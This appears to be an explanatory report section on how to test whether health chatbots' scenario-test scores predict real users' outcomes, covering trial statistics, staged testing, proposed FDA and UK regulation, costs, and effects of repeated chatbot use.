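The evaluator has to test the fitted line on new cases because it can fit the original ones partly by chance. With few cases, the evaluator can leave out one case at a time, fit the line to the rest and predict the result for the missing case. All the answers to a case must be left out together, or the evaluator would be predicting some people's answers from other people's answers to the same case. Leaving out each model in turn shows whether the relation is likely to hold for future models.

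The predictions also have to be more accurate than a guess made without the scenario test, such as people's average score on the other cases. If that average were 43%, it would have missed the 40% in the example by only 3 points. One case is too few to judge by, but if the average predicted results as well as the line did across many cases, the scenario scores would be useless for predicting users' results.

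The four meanings of "predict" call for different comparisons:

| What the score should predict | What to compare | What the study needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Predicted and actual user-assisted scores on new cases | Cases typical of real use |
| Ranking | The order of the models alone and with users | Several models |
| Which cases go wrong | Model-alone and user-assisted scores, case by case | Many cases |
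| Uplift | The model's lead over people without it, and the uplift | A control group |

### What ten cases and three models can show

The Oxford trial provides strong evidence about level, weak evidence about which cases go wrong and almost none about ranking.

Chance is unlikely to have moved the 13-point gap for dispositions by more than about 3 points on the ten cases in the trial, but other cases might give a different gap. If the gap had a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, the average over all similar cases could be anywhere from about zero to 27 points. The gap of about 61 points for conditions would stay far above zero under the same assumption, although the marking rule probably inflated it.

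Researchers have to score each case separately to find out which ones go wrong. Each model's users gave 600 answers, or about 60 per case. If 43% of the answers to a case are right, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 60), or about 6 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 56%. Two cases on which users scored 38% and 48% might be equally hard.

The small number of cases is a bigger problem. If the model-alone and user-assisted scores correlated at 0.5 across ten cases, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the scenario score could be useless or an excellent guide. With 48 cases, as in the Chinese trial of DeepSeek, the interval for the same correlation would be about 0.25 to 0.69.

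Bean and colleagues could have learned more about this question from the same number of people by spreading each model's 600 answers over 40 cases, with 15 answers per case. Each case's score would be less precise, with a standard error of about 13 points. If the cases' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the extra noise would lower an expected correlation of 0.5 to about 0.44. But the confidence interval would narrow to about 0.15 to 0.66, which excludes zero. However, doctors would have to write and agree on 30 more cases.

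Noise in the scenario scores causes a different problem, because it makes the fitted line too flat. Some cases get a high score by luck, and users do no better on those than on others. On average:

fitted slope = true slope × real variance / (real variance + noise variance)

Some topics in the Oxford trial had very few exam questions, so chance alone would typically move a model's score on a topic by about 11 points if it got about 75% of the questions right. If the model's real ability varied between topics by the same amount, this noise would make the fitted slope half the true one. Noise explains much less of the flat slopes for the simulated patients, because most of their disposition scores were the same in all ten runs. Noise in people's scores does not flatten the slope on average, but it makes the estimate less certain.

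A scenario test also can't show which cases are hard if the model gets nearly all of them right. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested without users, so their scores couldn't vary much from case to case. Harder cases or a stricter marking rule would produce more variation to compare with users' results.

Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so a worthless test would get the order right one time in six. With five models, it would do so one time in 120. The users' scores must also differ enough between models to establish an order. The Oxford groups were within about two points of each other on dispositions. Detecting even a 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 1,550 answers per model, more than twice as many as the trial collected.

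### Testing in stages

Developers can't run a large trial for every small change to a model, so it makes sense to begin with cheap tests and move on to more realistic ones. Bean and colleagues recommend this too, with more realistic conditions once models succeed in experiments like theirs. Each stage should have its own standard:

1. **Scripts.** The model should recommend suitable care when it has all the facts, whether it answers freely or chooses from a list. Developers should report under-triage and over-triage separately.
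2. **Simulated users.** The model should ask for missing facts that would change its advice, and it should keep to a correct warning when the user makes light of it. The developer should fix the failures and put little weight on the success rate.
3. **Role-playing participants.** People with the chatbot should choose care better than people using their normal sources, without missing more emergencies.
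4. **Supervised use.** Real patients should use the chatbot while a clinician watches, as in the AMIE study. The clinician should rarely have to correct dangerous advice, and researchers should check the advice against what later turned out to be wrong with the patient.
5. **Monitoring after release.** The developer should look for rare failures and changes after updates, and should contact some users to find out what they did.

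Many current tests cover only part of the first stage. According to *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026), all the reusable tests it reviewed used a single turn, and only one had verified its scoring method.

The early stages should screen out clear failures but not require near-perfect scores. A chatbot that asks a good question before answering may lose marks on a one-message test, even though it could help users more than other chatbots.

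Developers should also test a few models with mediocre script scores in role-play, as long as the participants are not asking about their own health. If only models with script scores above 90% reach human testing, nobody can find out whether a model with 75% would have done just as well with users. Universities have a similar problem with entrance exams, since they never see what grades rejected applicants would have earned.

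### What regulators have proposed

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2025, Medical Device Network reported the agency's view that static benchmarks and tests on past data are not designed to predict how devices behave in real use. Many AI devices on the US market had mainly undergone these kinds of tests.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a possible alternative in its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the law firm WSGR, developers would test the finished product, with its instructions, safeguards and interface, instead of relying on results for the underlying model. They would run benchmarks first, then seek "clinical confirmation" under realistic conditions.

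Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour:

- testing the product on past patients' data
- running it alongside normal care with its output hidden
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- running a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

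The paper suggests that some products would not need a prospective study. This could be a major weakness, because the other four methods needn't measure what a member of the public decides after reading the advice, so a chatbot could pass without anyone measuring its interaction gap.

Other parts of the paper could address that gap. According to WSGR, the FDA asks whether some uses call for assessing the person and the AI together, and whether to compare the result with the care people would otherwise get. For a health chatbot, that would mean measuring the user-assisted score and the uplift over that care.

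As Innolitics describes them, the proposed benchmarks would also address several faults in scenario tests by covering follow-up questions, long conversations and different wordings of the same question. They would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a failure, and would still treat a firm recommendation as firm if "talk to your doctor" were added. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that products for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise mistakes.

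The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests only one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

That is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for skipping trials with users. The FDA paper suggests repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations and checking whether performance drifts. Transcripts don't show what patients left out or whether they followed the advice, so monitoring could replace some of a trial's evidence only if it included follow-up with users.

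None of this is policy yet, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. Covington also notes that the new paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, so it's unclear how much of what a general chatbot does would be covered. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November.

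At a meeting in November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that offered therapy for depression. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, without a clinician's oversight.

In Britain, an independent commission proposed a staged system in September 2026, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to L-plates for learner drivers. New models would work under close supervision and tight limits until they had proved safe in real use, and monitoring would continue while they remained in service. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October. The medicines and devices regulator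 still has to put the system into practice, and its value will depend on what evidence is required before a model's restrictions are lifted.

### How long human trials take and what they cost

Human trials can collect data quickly. The Oxford trial did so in less than eight weeks, from 21 August to 14 October 2024. The journal received the paper in May 2025, accepted it in October and published it in February 2026, by which time the three models tested were out of date. Most of the delay came from analysis, writing and publication. A developer testing its own model could act on the results as soon as it had analysed them.

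Eight weeks is still a long time to hold back a release, and that doesn't include preparation, during which Bean and colleagues ran three pilot studies to improve the instructions and interface. A developer that already had cases, software and willing participants could probably work faster.

Paying participants was cheap. The 1,298 people in the analysis received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. At that rate, testing one more model with 300 people, each answering two cases, would cost £675, and a new control group would cost another £675. Detecting a 5-point difference between models would take 1,550 answers per model, which would cost about £1,750. These figures exclude recruitment fees, computing and the time of the researchers and seven doctors, which probably cost far more, but developers can reuse much of that work.

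Supervised trials with real patients are much harder to repeat. A physician had to watch every conversation in the AMIE study, so developers would have to save such trials for new products and major changes.

For routine updates, a developer or regulator could keep a standing panel of people who test each new model. Each round should include a new control group, because the search engines people would otherwise use are changing too. Keeping one older model in every round would also help, because a rise in its users' scores would probably mean that the panel members had become better at using chatbots or that the cases had become easier.

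The cases would have to stay secret. Bean and colleagues wrote new cases so that the models could not have seen them in training, but they later published the full texts online, where developers of newer models may have collected them. WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether independent organisations could keep test data confidential. These organisations could retire some cases after each round and publish them for other researchers to check.

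A panel would gradually provide the evidence on ranking that the Oxford trial lacks, since every new model would add a scenario score and a score with users. After ten or fifteen models, researchers could see whether the model with the best scenario score usually works best with users. If so, developers could rely on scripts for small updates and save the panel for larger ones.

### People who use a chatbot repeatedly

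Panel members would become more practised with chatbots, as many members of the public do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows how trials can measure the effects of practice. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of people receiving advice from algorithms, and only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

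They define four effects. The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes the first time someone uses it. The habituation effect is the further difference that earlier use makes. The global effect combines these two, comparing people who have always had the tool with people who have never had it. The skilling effect compares people who have lost the tool with people who never had it.

Suppose that panel members judge one medical case a month for a year. In the last month, the results are:

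| Access to the chatbot | Right level of care |
|---|---|
| Never | 43% |
| For the first time this month | 48% |
| All year | 45% |
| Until last month, but not this month | 40% |

The immediate effect is +5 points and the habituation effect is −3, so the global effect is +2. A trial with first-time users would overstate the benefit to regular users. The skilling effect is −3, so people who had relied on the chatbot chose worse care without it than people who had never used it.

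With repeated use, people may learn which questions to ask and when to doubt the answers, in which case a short trial would make the chatbot look worse than it is. But they may also start accepting everything it recommends, or ignore its warnings after too many false alarms. The Oxford participants judged at most two cases each, so their results can't show which happens, although some had probably used chatbots before.

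Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never have it, some gain it at staggered times, and some lose it at staggered times. Many existing trials instead choose at random, for each decision, whether the person gets advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased estimate of the global effect. In their examples, the bias arises because people who get advice on only some decisions have had less practice with the tool than people who always have it.

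Their design divides participants among many groups, so the estimate of the global effect is less precise than in a simple trial with the same number of people. They suggest considering the simple design when there are few participants.

Wang and Baiocchi tested their methods mathematically and with simulations. They assume that a tool gives a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. Chatbots usually don't meet either assumption, though Wang and Baiocchi argue that the same ideas apply. A panel would need one version of a chatbot to stay available for the whole year. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether people had changed how they used it or the developer had changed the model.
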